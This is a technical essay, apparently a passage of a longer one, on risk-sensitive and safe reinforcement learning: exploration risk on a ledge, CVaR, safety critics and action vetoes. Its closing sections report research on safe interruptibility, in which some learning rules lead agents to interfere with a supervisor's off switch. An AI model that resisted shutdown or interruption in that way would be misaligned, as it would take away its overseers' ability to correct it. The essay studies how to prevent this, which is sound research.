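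The remaining difficulty is estimation. A risk measure usually depends on the whole distribution of next states, and one observed transition reveals little about that. Ruszczyński and Zhang's solution, in a paper they revised in November 2026, is to draw a small batch of N possible next states for the same action. In terms of rewards, one version of their target is:

```
target = r + (1 − m) × average of V(s′₁), …, V(s′_N)  +  m × lowest of V(s′₁), …, V(s′_N)
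```

The weight m lies between 0 and 1. With m = 1 and N = 2, the lift's cost is the average cost of the worse of two trips. The probability that at least one trip gets stuck is 9.75%, so the cost is 8 + 52 × 0.0975 = 13.1, and the robot takes the ramp. The batch is deliberately small because the risk measure is the expected worst of two trips, so each batch gives an unbiased target. The method needs a simulator because it must repeat the same action from the same state, which a robot in a real building cannot do.

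Ruszczyński and Zhang combine this target with linear function approximation and bound the regret, which they measure against the best policy under the same risk measure. With d features, H steps per episode, K episodes and N of at least 2, the bound grows as:

```
d^(3/2) × H × N^(H−1) × √K      (ignoring logarithmic factors)
```

Quadrupling the number of episodes halves the bound on average regret per episode. Episode length affects the bound much more. With N = 2, the factor N^(H−1) is 128 for eight steps and more than 500 trillion for fifty. Earlier work proved a lower bound of this kind for exponential utility, so some exponential dependence on length is unavoidable in general.

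Both tests used short episodes. In one, eight jobs of random value arrive in turn, and the agent assigns each to one of the remaining workers, who differ in ability. When the reward for each assignment was deterministic, the risk-averse policy lowered the standard deviation of the total reward from 0.608 to 0.585 and the average from 2.449 to 2.432. In the other test, the agent divides its capital among five options with unknown payoffs. Over four rounds, the risk-averse policy sometimes had a higher average as well as a smaller spread. Ruszczyński and Zhang suspect that caution made up for their crude approximation of the values. Over eight rounds, the policy showed the usual trade-off, with a standard deviation about 2.8% lower and an average about 0.4% lower.

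### The test on a deterministic ledge

On the ledge, every action has one certain result. If the target policy is also greedy, as in Q-learning, only one return is possible from any tile, and taking the ledge from the fork always returns −10.

When a return is certain, all four statistics equal that return. For a return of −10, exponential utility gives −(1/λ) ln exp(10λ) = −10. If a distribution has only one value, its worst tenth and its worst case are both that value. The ledge therefore scores −10 and the detour −12 under all four statistics, so the robot takes the ledge however risk-averse the designer makes it.

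For the weighted-surprise rule, the proof takes a little more work because the rule never mentions the distribution of returns. At its fixed point, the weighted surprises average to zero over the possible next states:

```
Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) × (1 − w sign(δ)) × δ = 0
```

In a random environment, good and bad surprises can cancel, as they did for the lift. In a deterministic one, the sum has a single term, so that term must be zero. The factor 1 − w sign(δ) is positive because w lies strictly between −1 and 1, so δ itself must be zero:

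```
Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ max_b Q(s′,b)
```

This is the optimal Bellman equation, whose only solution is Q*. The weight w has dropped out.

Neuneier and Mihatsch's paper bounds how much average return the risk-averse policy gives up, and this bound leads to the same conclusion. It is proportional to w and to the gap between Q* and Heger's worst-case Q-function. They describe this gap as the amount of risk inherent in the problem. On the ledge the gap is zero, even though a robot with ε = 0.1 falls on more than one trip in five.

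The weight w does affect learning before the estimates settle. With w = 0.5, the agent corrects an estimate downwards three times as fast as upwards. If the robot starts out underestimating the ledge's value, it therefore stays on the detour longer, but only until its estimates become accurate.

Mini-batches do not help either, because every draw from a deterministic step gives the same state, so the average and lowest values are equal. García and Fernández list another approach, a criterion based on the probability of entering an error state, but it does not help because that probability is zero for a greedy target policy on the ledge. They explain that risk in the variance-based and worst-case criteria refers to the environment's own uncertainty, which does not include exploration.

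### Caution without risk aversion

Randomness in the environment can make even ordinary optimal values look cautious. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) studies an agent whose position is a single number, such as a bank balance. If the number reaches zero, the agent suffers a catastrophe and the episode ends. At each step, the agent chooses between a safe action with a fixed result and a gamble. It maximises its average discounted return and has no aversion to risk.

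In one setting, the safe action adds 1 to the balance. The gamble adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The optimal policy gambles when the balance is high but plays safe in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe, where losing one gamble would trigger it. Playing safe there yields a smaller average gain now but protects the larger gains expected later.

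When both actions lose on average, the pattern reverses. In another setting, the safe action always subtracts 16, while the gamble adds 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts 50, for an average loss of 18. The optimal policy plays safe at high balances but gambles in the 16 states nearest the catastrophe. Playing safe there would certainly cause the catastrophe on the next step, while winning the gamble would delay it. Chen solved 69 settings where both actions lose on average, and in all of them the agent gambled in the states closest to the catastrophe.

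Chen also trained a Q-learning agent that was not given the probabilities and explored with ε = 0.5 throughout. Its learned values had a correlation of 0.98 with the optimal values in the growing setting and 1.00 in the declining one, and it learned the same cautious and gambling regions. Correlation measures only whether two sets of values rise and fall together, so it would not reveal a constant error in the learned values. Still, the result fits the theory that Q-learning's values do not depend on how much the agent explores.

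The agent's real prospects near the edge were much worse than those values suggest. With two actions and ε = 0.5, an agent whose greedy action is safe still gambles a quarter of the time. In the 30 cautious states of the growing setting, it therefore has an 8.75% chance of catastrophe at every step. Q* leaves out these accidental gambles. The agent still learned about the rest of the range despite frequent disasters, because each episode started from a random balance.

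### Including exploration in the distribution

A risk-sensitive value covers exploration only if the distribution of returns includes the effects of the robot's random actions. One way is for the agent to sample its next action from the behaviour policy, as Sarsa does. Another is to move exploration into the environment with the surrogate process of Shani and colleagues, then apply any of the four statistics there.

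With ε = 0.1, a ledge trip costs 10 with probability 77.6%. The other trips end in a fall and cost between 100, for a fall on the first tile, and 109, for a fall on the last. The worst tenth of all trips consists entirely of falls on the last five tiles:

| Cost of trip | Share of all trips | Share counted in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 109 | 1.99% | 1.99% |
| 108 | 2.04% | 2.04% |
| 107 | 2.09% | 2.09% |
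| 106 | 2.15% | 2.15% |
| 105 | 2.20% | 1.73% |

The average cost of these trips is about 107.0, compared with a mean of 31.1 over all trips. The statistics now give very different values for the ledge, whereas all of them gave 10 before:

| Statistic | Ledge cost, greedy target policy | Ledge cost, exploration included (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 31.1 |
| Weighted surprises, w = 0.5 | 10 | 59.1 |
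| Exponential utility, λ = 0.05 | 10 | 75.2 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 10 | 107.0 |
| Worst case | 10 | 109 |

The detour's total penalty is 12 in every case. The weighted-surprise figure comes from applying the unequal weights to the errors measured against Sarsa's target. On the ledge, these weights have the same effect as raising the chance of a fall at each step from 2.5% to 7.1%, the chance an ordinary Sarsa agent would face at ε ≈ 0.29. Applying CVaR separately at each step, instead of to the whole trip, gives 97.2, because the calculation then uses a 25% chance of a fall at each step.

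Expected Sarsa's target would not work here because it averages over the next action before calculating the surprise, so the statistic cannot respond to the spread from exploration. On a deterministic ledge, every surprise is again zero at the fixed point, and the ledge's cost would be 31.1 at any w.

At ε = 0.1 the plain average already favours the detour, so a risk-averse statistic does not change the robot's choice. It does when exploration is rarer:

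| ε | Trips that end in a fall | Average ledge cost | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.25% | 10.2 | 12.4 |
| 0.005 | 1.2% | 11.2 | 21.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 12.3 | 33.4 |
| 0.1 | 22.4% | 31.1 | 107.0 |
| 0.2 | 40.1% | 47.8 | 108.0 |

If routes are compared by the worst tenth of their returns, the detour becomes better once ε exceeds about 0.00085, a tenth of the threshold for the average return. At ε = 0.005, a robot that maximizes the average return takes the ledge and falls about once in 80 trips. A robot that maximizes the worst tenth takes the detour, and its average return is 0.8 lower per trip. Whether the detour is worthwhile depends on whether a penalty of 100 fully reflects how bad a fall is.

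CVaR also becomes insensitive to added danger once the worst tenth of outcomes are all falls. Doubling ε from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the average cost by more than half but raises CVaR by only 1. The worst-case cost is even less informative, because it is 109 whether the robot explores on one step in ten or one in a million.

### Two separate choices

A designer therefore chooses both which next action to assume when computing the value and which statistic of the subsequent returns to use. In the lift example, replacing the average with the worst tenth of returns makes the robot take the ramp even if the target policy is greedy. On the ledge, the same replacement has no effect until the value also includes the robot's random actions. The following table lists the methods so far.

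| Next action assumed | Average over what the environment does | More weight on bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The best one | Q-learning, double Q-learning | Q-learning with exponential utility, weighted surprises, mini-batch risk measures or the worst case; CVaR of a greedy policy's returns |
| The behaviour policy's | Sarsa, Expected Sarsa, α-optimal values, policy gradients that include their own randomness | Sarsa with weighted surprises; CVaR of the behaviour policy's returns; any risk-sensitive method in the surrogate process |
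| One from a policy tied to a reference | G-learning, Safe-Support Q-learning | Possible, but not part of either method |
| Sometimes the worst one | Q(κ), Expected Sarsa(κ) | Possible, but not part of either method |

G-learning and exponential utility both use the logarithm of an average of exponentials, but they apply it to different things. G-learning applies it to the agent's own actions and gives more weight to the best of them. Exponential utility gives more weight to the worst outcomes, and with a greedy target policy it covers only the environment's randomness. If the agent's random actions are also included, the formula has the same form as G-learning's with a negative β. On the tile beside the stairs, where the four actions are worth 10, 6, 3 and −20, the average value for a robot with ε = 0.1 is 8.98. Exponential utility with λ = 0.1 lowers this to 5.85, mostly because of the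 one move in 40 that goes down the stairs.

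## When it helps that values ignore the executed action

A robot that follows a cautious value function keeps taking the detour after its random moves have stopped, even though Q* is exactly right from then on. A designer can instead keep Q* as the learning target and handle exploration risk separately. This works because Q-learning's update does not depend on which action the agent executes next or who chose it.

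### Training first and deploying later

*On-Policy Learning* recommends Sarsa for an agent that explores in the world, and suggests that Q-learning may suit one that learns offline and then acts without exploring. In a simulator, the robot can fall off the ledge thousands of times and lose only computing time. If it trains there with Sarsa at ε = 0.1, it will take 12 steps on every trip after deployment when 10 would be enough.

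The loss can be larger. In the textbook's small grid, the first move that Sarsa prefers with 20% exploration loses at least 16% of the return once exploration stops. With the 50-step detour from the section on pessimistic values, a robot using κ = 0.1 would waste 40 steps on every trip.

If the robot has to train in the real building, the choice between Q-learning and Sarsa depends on how long it will work afterwards. At ε = 0.1, once both methods have settled on a route, the average penalty per training trip is 31.1 with Q-learning and 12 with Sarsa. After deployment, the penalty per trip is 2 lower on Q-learning's route. A robot that makes 1,000 such training trips therefore needs about 9,550 later trips to make up the difference, assuming that a penalty of 100 covers the full damage of a fall.

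Fading exploration partly helps, because Sarsa also converges to Q* if exploration fades slowly enough. But the robot has to revisit the ledge to learn that it has become safer. In the ledge example, the robot chooses its route without randomness, so once it prefers the detour it never goes back, and its estimate for the ledge stays near −31.1. If it instead tried the ledge on one trip in 100, it would collect at most ten new experiences of each ledge tile in 1,000 trips. With a step size of 0.1, ten updates close only 65% of the gap between an estimate and a fixed target, and the estimate at the fork must close about 90% of its gap before the ledge looks better. The designer could also keep two tables, following Sarsa's during training and switching to Q-learning's at deployment, but the Q-learning table would still need experience of the ledge, and the robot gets little of it while following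 Sarsa's.

All this assumes that the deployed robot acts without randomness. If its motors carry it over the edge more than about once in 470 ledge steps, the detour is better even with exploration off. Q-learning will learn to take the detour in that case only if the simulator includes the faulty motors.

### A safeguard that vetoes actions

Because Q-learning can learn from actions that something else selected, a separate program can block dangerous ones while Q-learning continues to estimate Q*.

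On the ledge, a perfect safeguard replaces each fatal move with a step forward. The robot can keep exploring with ε = 0.1 and never fall, so each trip along the ledge has a return of −10, as Q* predicts. The safeguard makes Q* accurate by changing the robot's behaviour, rather than fitting the values to the behaviour as Sarsa does. Even with an imperfect safeguard, the ledge is the better route at ε = 0.1 if the safeguard catches more than about 91.5% of the fatal moves.

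Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, combine Q-learning with a safeguard of this kind. The agent starts with a rough model of how its own actions move it, which may be wrong, and can see which nearby states are unsafe. Before each move it looks a few steps ahead and estimates the danger of every action:

```
D₁(s,a) = probability that a leads straight to an unsafe state

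D_h(s,a) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) × [ 1 if s′ is unsafe, otherwise max_b D_{h−1}(s′,b) ]
```

The estimate is pessimistic because the maximum corresponds to taking the most dangerous action at each later step. The safeguard blocks every action whose danger reaches a threshold the designer sets. It ranks the remaining actions from safest to most dangerous, and at first permits only the safest. The agent takes the permitted action with the best Q-value after a deduction for danger. It then observes the result, improves its model of its own movements and applies the ordinary Q-learning update.

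Two things relax as the agent visits a state more often: the safeguard permits more of the ranked actions, and it looks fewer steps ahead. At the fork, a two-step look-ahead gives the ledge a danger of 1, because the worst move from the first ledge tile is fatal. A one-step look-ahead gives it a danger of 0, so the ledge becomes available. On the ledge itself, the one-step check permits the three forward moves and blocks the fatal one. (A two-step check would leave the robot with no permitted move on most ledge tiles, since every forward move leads to another tile with a fatal action.)

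Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the method on a slippery 20 × 20 grid, where the agent had to cross a bridge between unsafe areas. Its moves worked as intended 85% of the time, but its initial model assumed they always would. Over 500 learning episodes, the agent ended in an unsafe state 36.5% of the time with plain Q-learning and never with the safeguard. The safeguard also let learning converge in 170 episodes instead of 500. However, the researchers had set the danger threshold close to the grid's true slipperiness and the viewing distance close to the width of the gap, which a designer could not do in an unknown building.

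In a version of Pacman with more than 80,000 states, the safeguard reduced the share of episodes in which a ghost caught the agent from 52.7% to 10.8%. Hasanbeig and colleagues also report that the first win without the safeguard took 80,000 episodes, which is hard to reconcile with their reported success rate of 47% over 20,000 episodes. In another grid, with two routes to the target, they show that the danger threshold can change the policy the agent finally learns, so a strict threshold can impose the same permanent detour as a cautious value function.

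A permanent veto also leaves the vetoed actions at their starting values in the Q-table, which can distort the maximum, as discussed for Safe-Support Q-learning. One remedy is to exclude vetoed actions from the maximum. If the set of vetoed actions is fixed, Q-learning then converges to the best values available without them, and these equal Q* if some optimal policy never takes a vetoed action.

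### Learning the probability of failure

Looking two steps ahead is not enough if a danger takes longer to develop. A **safety critic** is a second value function that estimates the probability of eventual failure, separately from reward. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define it by a Bellman equation:

```
F(s,a) = 1                                      if s is a failure state
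F(s,a) = γ_F × average of F(s′,a′)              otherwise
```

The discount γ_F limits how far back a failure raises the critic's estimates of failure probability. To select an action, the agent discards those whose estimated probability is above a threshold and chooses among the rest.

The next action a′ has to come from some policy, so we must again choose between Q* and Q^π. Without discounting, a robot that explores with ε = 0.1 has a 22.4% chance of failure when it enters the ledge. With a veto threshold of 5%, a critic trained on that behaviour would never let the robot enter the ledge. But once the critic blocks the fatal moves, the true probability of failure is zero. Srinivasan and colleagues noticed that data from early random policies can make a cautious action look dangerous because reckless actions followed it. They therefore train the critic on the policy that already obeys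 its vetoes.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) goes further and assumes that the agent will take the safest possible actions from then on. The resulting risk estimate is never higher than one based on the task policy, so it leaves the agent more room to explore. It is correct only if something takes over and steers the agent to safety when necessary.

Srinivasan and colleagues trained their critic on easier tasks, where failures were tolerable, and then used it while the agent learned harder ones. In a simulated world with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell on only 1% of attempts. A simulated four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell about 5% of the time, and roughly three times as often without the critic. On a third task, turning a cube with a robotic hand, the critic was too cautious, so the agent dropped the cube less often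 but did the task less well. At the bridge, the agent went round the lava when the threshold was 5% and crossed between the pits when it was 20%, even though its movements were noisy in both cases.

A related method looks for **dead ends**, which are states from which failure is certain whatever the agent does. A robot with an almost flat battery at the bottom of a steep ramp may have dozens of moves left, none of which can get it to the dock. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed using an auxiliary value function to limit how often any exploration policy takes actions that lead to such states. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, adapted the idea to recorded data. Their function Q_D gives −1 for a bad ending and 0 for everything else,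 with no discounting, and assumes the best later actions. The lowest achievable probability of failure after an action is then −Q_D*(s, a), and the rule for a policy π is:

```
π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D*(s,a)
```

If an action leads to failure at least 80% of the time, the agent may choose it at most 20% of the time. On the ledge, the limit is 0 for stepping off and 1 for stepping forward, which is what the robot needs. The rule is much weaker for moderate risks, since it lets an agent take an action with a 10% chance of failure up to 90% of the time. An agent that takes the risky action that often has about a 61% chance of failing within ten choices, even if a safe alternative is available each time.

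The 2021 study applied the method to records of intensive-care patients with sepsis and estimated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. These figures come from learned values and past records, so they identify treatments worth investigating but do not prove that they did harm. Fatemi and colleagues also point out that the usual overestimation of values makes dangerous actions look safer here, so the method tends to miss dangers more often than it raises false alarms.

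### Learning about danger without accidents

Srinivasan and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, that an agent seems to need experience of unsafe states to learn what is unsafe. Pre-training in a simulator and learning from old records still rely on accidents, either simulated ones or ones that already happened. A simulator may also lack the danger that matters, such as a wet floor at the top of the stairs.

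*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates safety from rules instead of from accidents. A rule-based program uses the agent's sensor readings to calculate the probability that a single action is safe. A critic then estimates the safety of longer manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction, by multiplying the safety of the present step by the estimated safety of the remaining ones. If the rules rate each of ten steps as 99% safe, the estimate for the whole manoeuvre settles at about 90%, even if the agent has never crashed.

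Ascari and colleagues tested this in a simulated city where a school route became unsafe at certain times. On the larger map, an agent with a pre-trained critic had almost no violations. A critic that learned alongside the agent reduced violations by 87% compared with an unprotected agent using the same manoeuvres, and by 83% compared with one trained under a safety constraint. The tests assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors. If a designer can already recognise an unsafe step, the method spares the agent from having to learn it through accidents, but it offers little help with a hazard nobody has described.

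In *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), a critic estimates both the risk of an action and how much evidence supports that estimate. If the risk is too high or there is too little evidence, a recovery policy takes over until the task policy proposes acceptable actions again. The agent records the action it actually executed and keeps its normal off-policy update. In two simulated tasks and a real robot task, plugging in a USB connector, the method reduced unsafe events by 13% to 57% compared with earlier recovery methods. But the critic and the recovery policy both learned from demonstrations, including demonstrations of failure, and Shithil and Liu do not guarantee zero violations. A safeguard that blocks unfamiliar actions would also keep the robot out of the harmless storeroom from the section on soft updates.

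A successful safeguard also removes its own source of unsafe examples. As violations become rare, a critic trained on recent experience learns mostly from safe examples and can forget dangers it had learned to recognise. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) therefore keeps unsafe experience in a separate memory. Recent work has reduced the number of accidents an agent must have while learning a task, but most of it still relies on failures from some source.

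### When a person intervenes

Values that ignore the executed action also help when a human supervisor can override the robot. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or do more valuable work outside. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot's values include these interruptions, it will value outdoor work less than the designers intended, even though the interruptions were never part of the task. The designers want the robot to learn as if nobody would interrupt it again.

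Orseau and Armstrong first change how the data represent an interruption. If a person picks the robot up, the robot records an unexplained change of position and treats it as a property of the environment, like wind, so Q-learning would include it in its values. They instead represent an interruption as a temporary policy imposed on the robot, so the data contain an action the robot carried out.

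With interruptions in this form, they prove that Q-learning still converges to Q*, provided the robot keeps trying every action. Sarsa does not, because its target includes the actions that the interruption imposed. A slightly modified Sarsa corrects this by using a hypothetical next action in the target, drawn from the agent's own policy, whatever the agent actually does next. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses the same problem for several agents that learn together.

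### Which learning rules ignore the difference

Langlois and Everitt's model of altered actions covers alterations by supervisors and by any other source. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a function that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's chosen policy. They analyse what Q-learning and three other learning rules converge to when the chosen and executed actions differ.

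| Learning rule | Next action used in the target | Effect of altered actions on what it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one | None |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's own policy | None |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one executed | Includes later alterations, but not one to the present action |
| Evolution strategies | None; the method compares the total reward of whole policies | Includes all alterations |

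Virtual Sarsa is essentially Orseau and Armstrong's modified rule. It is on-policy, yet it ends with the same values as Q-learning if exploration fades. How an algorithm responds to the alteration therefore depends on whether its target, or the total reward, includes the alteration. This corrects Leike and colleagues, who had explained the different responses of Q-learning and Sarsa by the fact that one is off-policy and the other on-policy. Empirical Sarsa has a further weakness, since its equations sometimes have no solution, and Langlois and Everitt prove convergence only for cases where a solution exists.

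They trained all four methods on two tasks from Leike and colleagues, the whisky task and one in which a supervisor may stop the agent. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the supervisor's off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but interfered with the switch. No method behaved well on both tasks, because each either included altered actions in its values or ignored them.

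A robot near the stairs should account for its own random moves, since they can hurt it. But it should ignore a supervisor's interventions, because they are not part of its task and may not continue after training. In both cases the executed action differs from the greedy one, so a rule that uses only executed actions treats them alike.

### Telling exploration from intervention

Logged data doesn't always show whether a robot was exploring or a supervisor intervened. Suppose one robot pauses at random on 5% of its steps, and a supervisor makes another robot pause at random on 5% of its steps. If each log contains only states, executed actions and rewards, the logs have the same distribution, so no learning rule could account for the pauses in one and ignore them in the other.

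The robot's software, however, knows which action it drew before anyone intervened. A log can therefore hold both the action after exploration and the action finally executed. Suppose a supervisor can make the robot wait on the first ledge tile, at the usual cost of 1 per step, and does so on three steps in four. The robot then waits there for three steps on average. With ε = 0.1 for its own moves, the three possible targets give these values at the fork:

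| Next action used in the target | Random moves | Supervisor's stops | Value of the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best one | Ignored | Ignored | −10 |
| One drawn from the robot's own epsilon-greedy policy | Included | Ignored | −31.1 |
| The one executed | Included | Included | −34.1 |

The middle row has the combination the designer wants. The detour costs 12, so the robot takes it because of its own random moves, not because of the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt's general convergence theorem also covers this target if the equation for its values has a solution, which Singh and colleagues had shown for a fixed ε. Expected Sarsa gives the same values if it averages over the robot's own action probabilities. So when the robot's own policy generates the exploration, the conflict comes from using the executed action in the target, and a designer can avoid the conflict.

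The whisky is harder to handle because it adds randomness that is not part of the robot's policy, so a target based on that policy leaves it out, just as it leaves out a supervisor's interventions. Recording the action chosen before the alteration, as described earlier, solves this only if the alteration depends on the robot's action probabilities in the current state and not on other features of its policy. The designer must also decide in advance which alterations count as part of the environment. A worn motor clearly does and a supervisor does not, but an automatic brake that will stay on the robot after training could reasonably be classified either way.

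Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted trips from the log is likely to introduce its own bias. Of 1,000 ledge trips at ε = 0.1, about 224 would end in a fall. If a supervisor stops 200 of those in time and the designer deletes them, 800 trips remain, with only 24 falls. The average cost in the log is then about 12.8, compared with 31.1 for a robot without a supervisor.

An agent ought to take some interruptions into account. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a shutdown at a fixed hour every night. The robot should not resist the shutdown, but should preferably not be halfway along the ledge when it happens. They suggest that this may need a completely different method.

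### Tables and repeated visits

All these proofs assume a table of values and require the agent to execute every action repeatedly. Langlois and Everitt note that epsilon-greedy exploration no longer ensures this when something can replace the agent's actions. If a supervisor always prevents an action, that action's entry in the table never changes, however often the agent selects it.

Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the probability of interruption approach 1 without ever reaching it. In one of their schedules, after n visits to a state, the robot explores with probability 1/√n and avoids interruption with probability 1/√n. After 10,000 visits, both probabilities are 1%. With four actions, the chance that the robot explores a particular one without interruption is then one in 40,000 per visit. These chances are just large enough for the theorem to hold, because they still add up to infinity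 over endless visits, but learning would be extremely slow. The schedule is also too dangerous near a staircase, because it must keep letting the robot try every action, including the fatal one, without interruption.

With neural networks, the executed actions can affect the learned values even under Q-learning's target. Interventions change which states the agent visits, and more training on some states alters the estimates for others. If a safeguard keeps the robot off the ledge, the network estimates the ledge's value from its training on the surrounding tiles. The proofs also don't cover constant step sizes. In the task with a supervisor, individual runs of virtual Sarsa went back and forth between leaving the off switch alone and interfering with it. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed step size was probably the cause.
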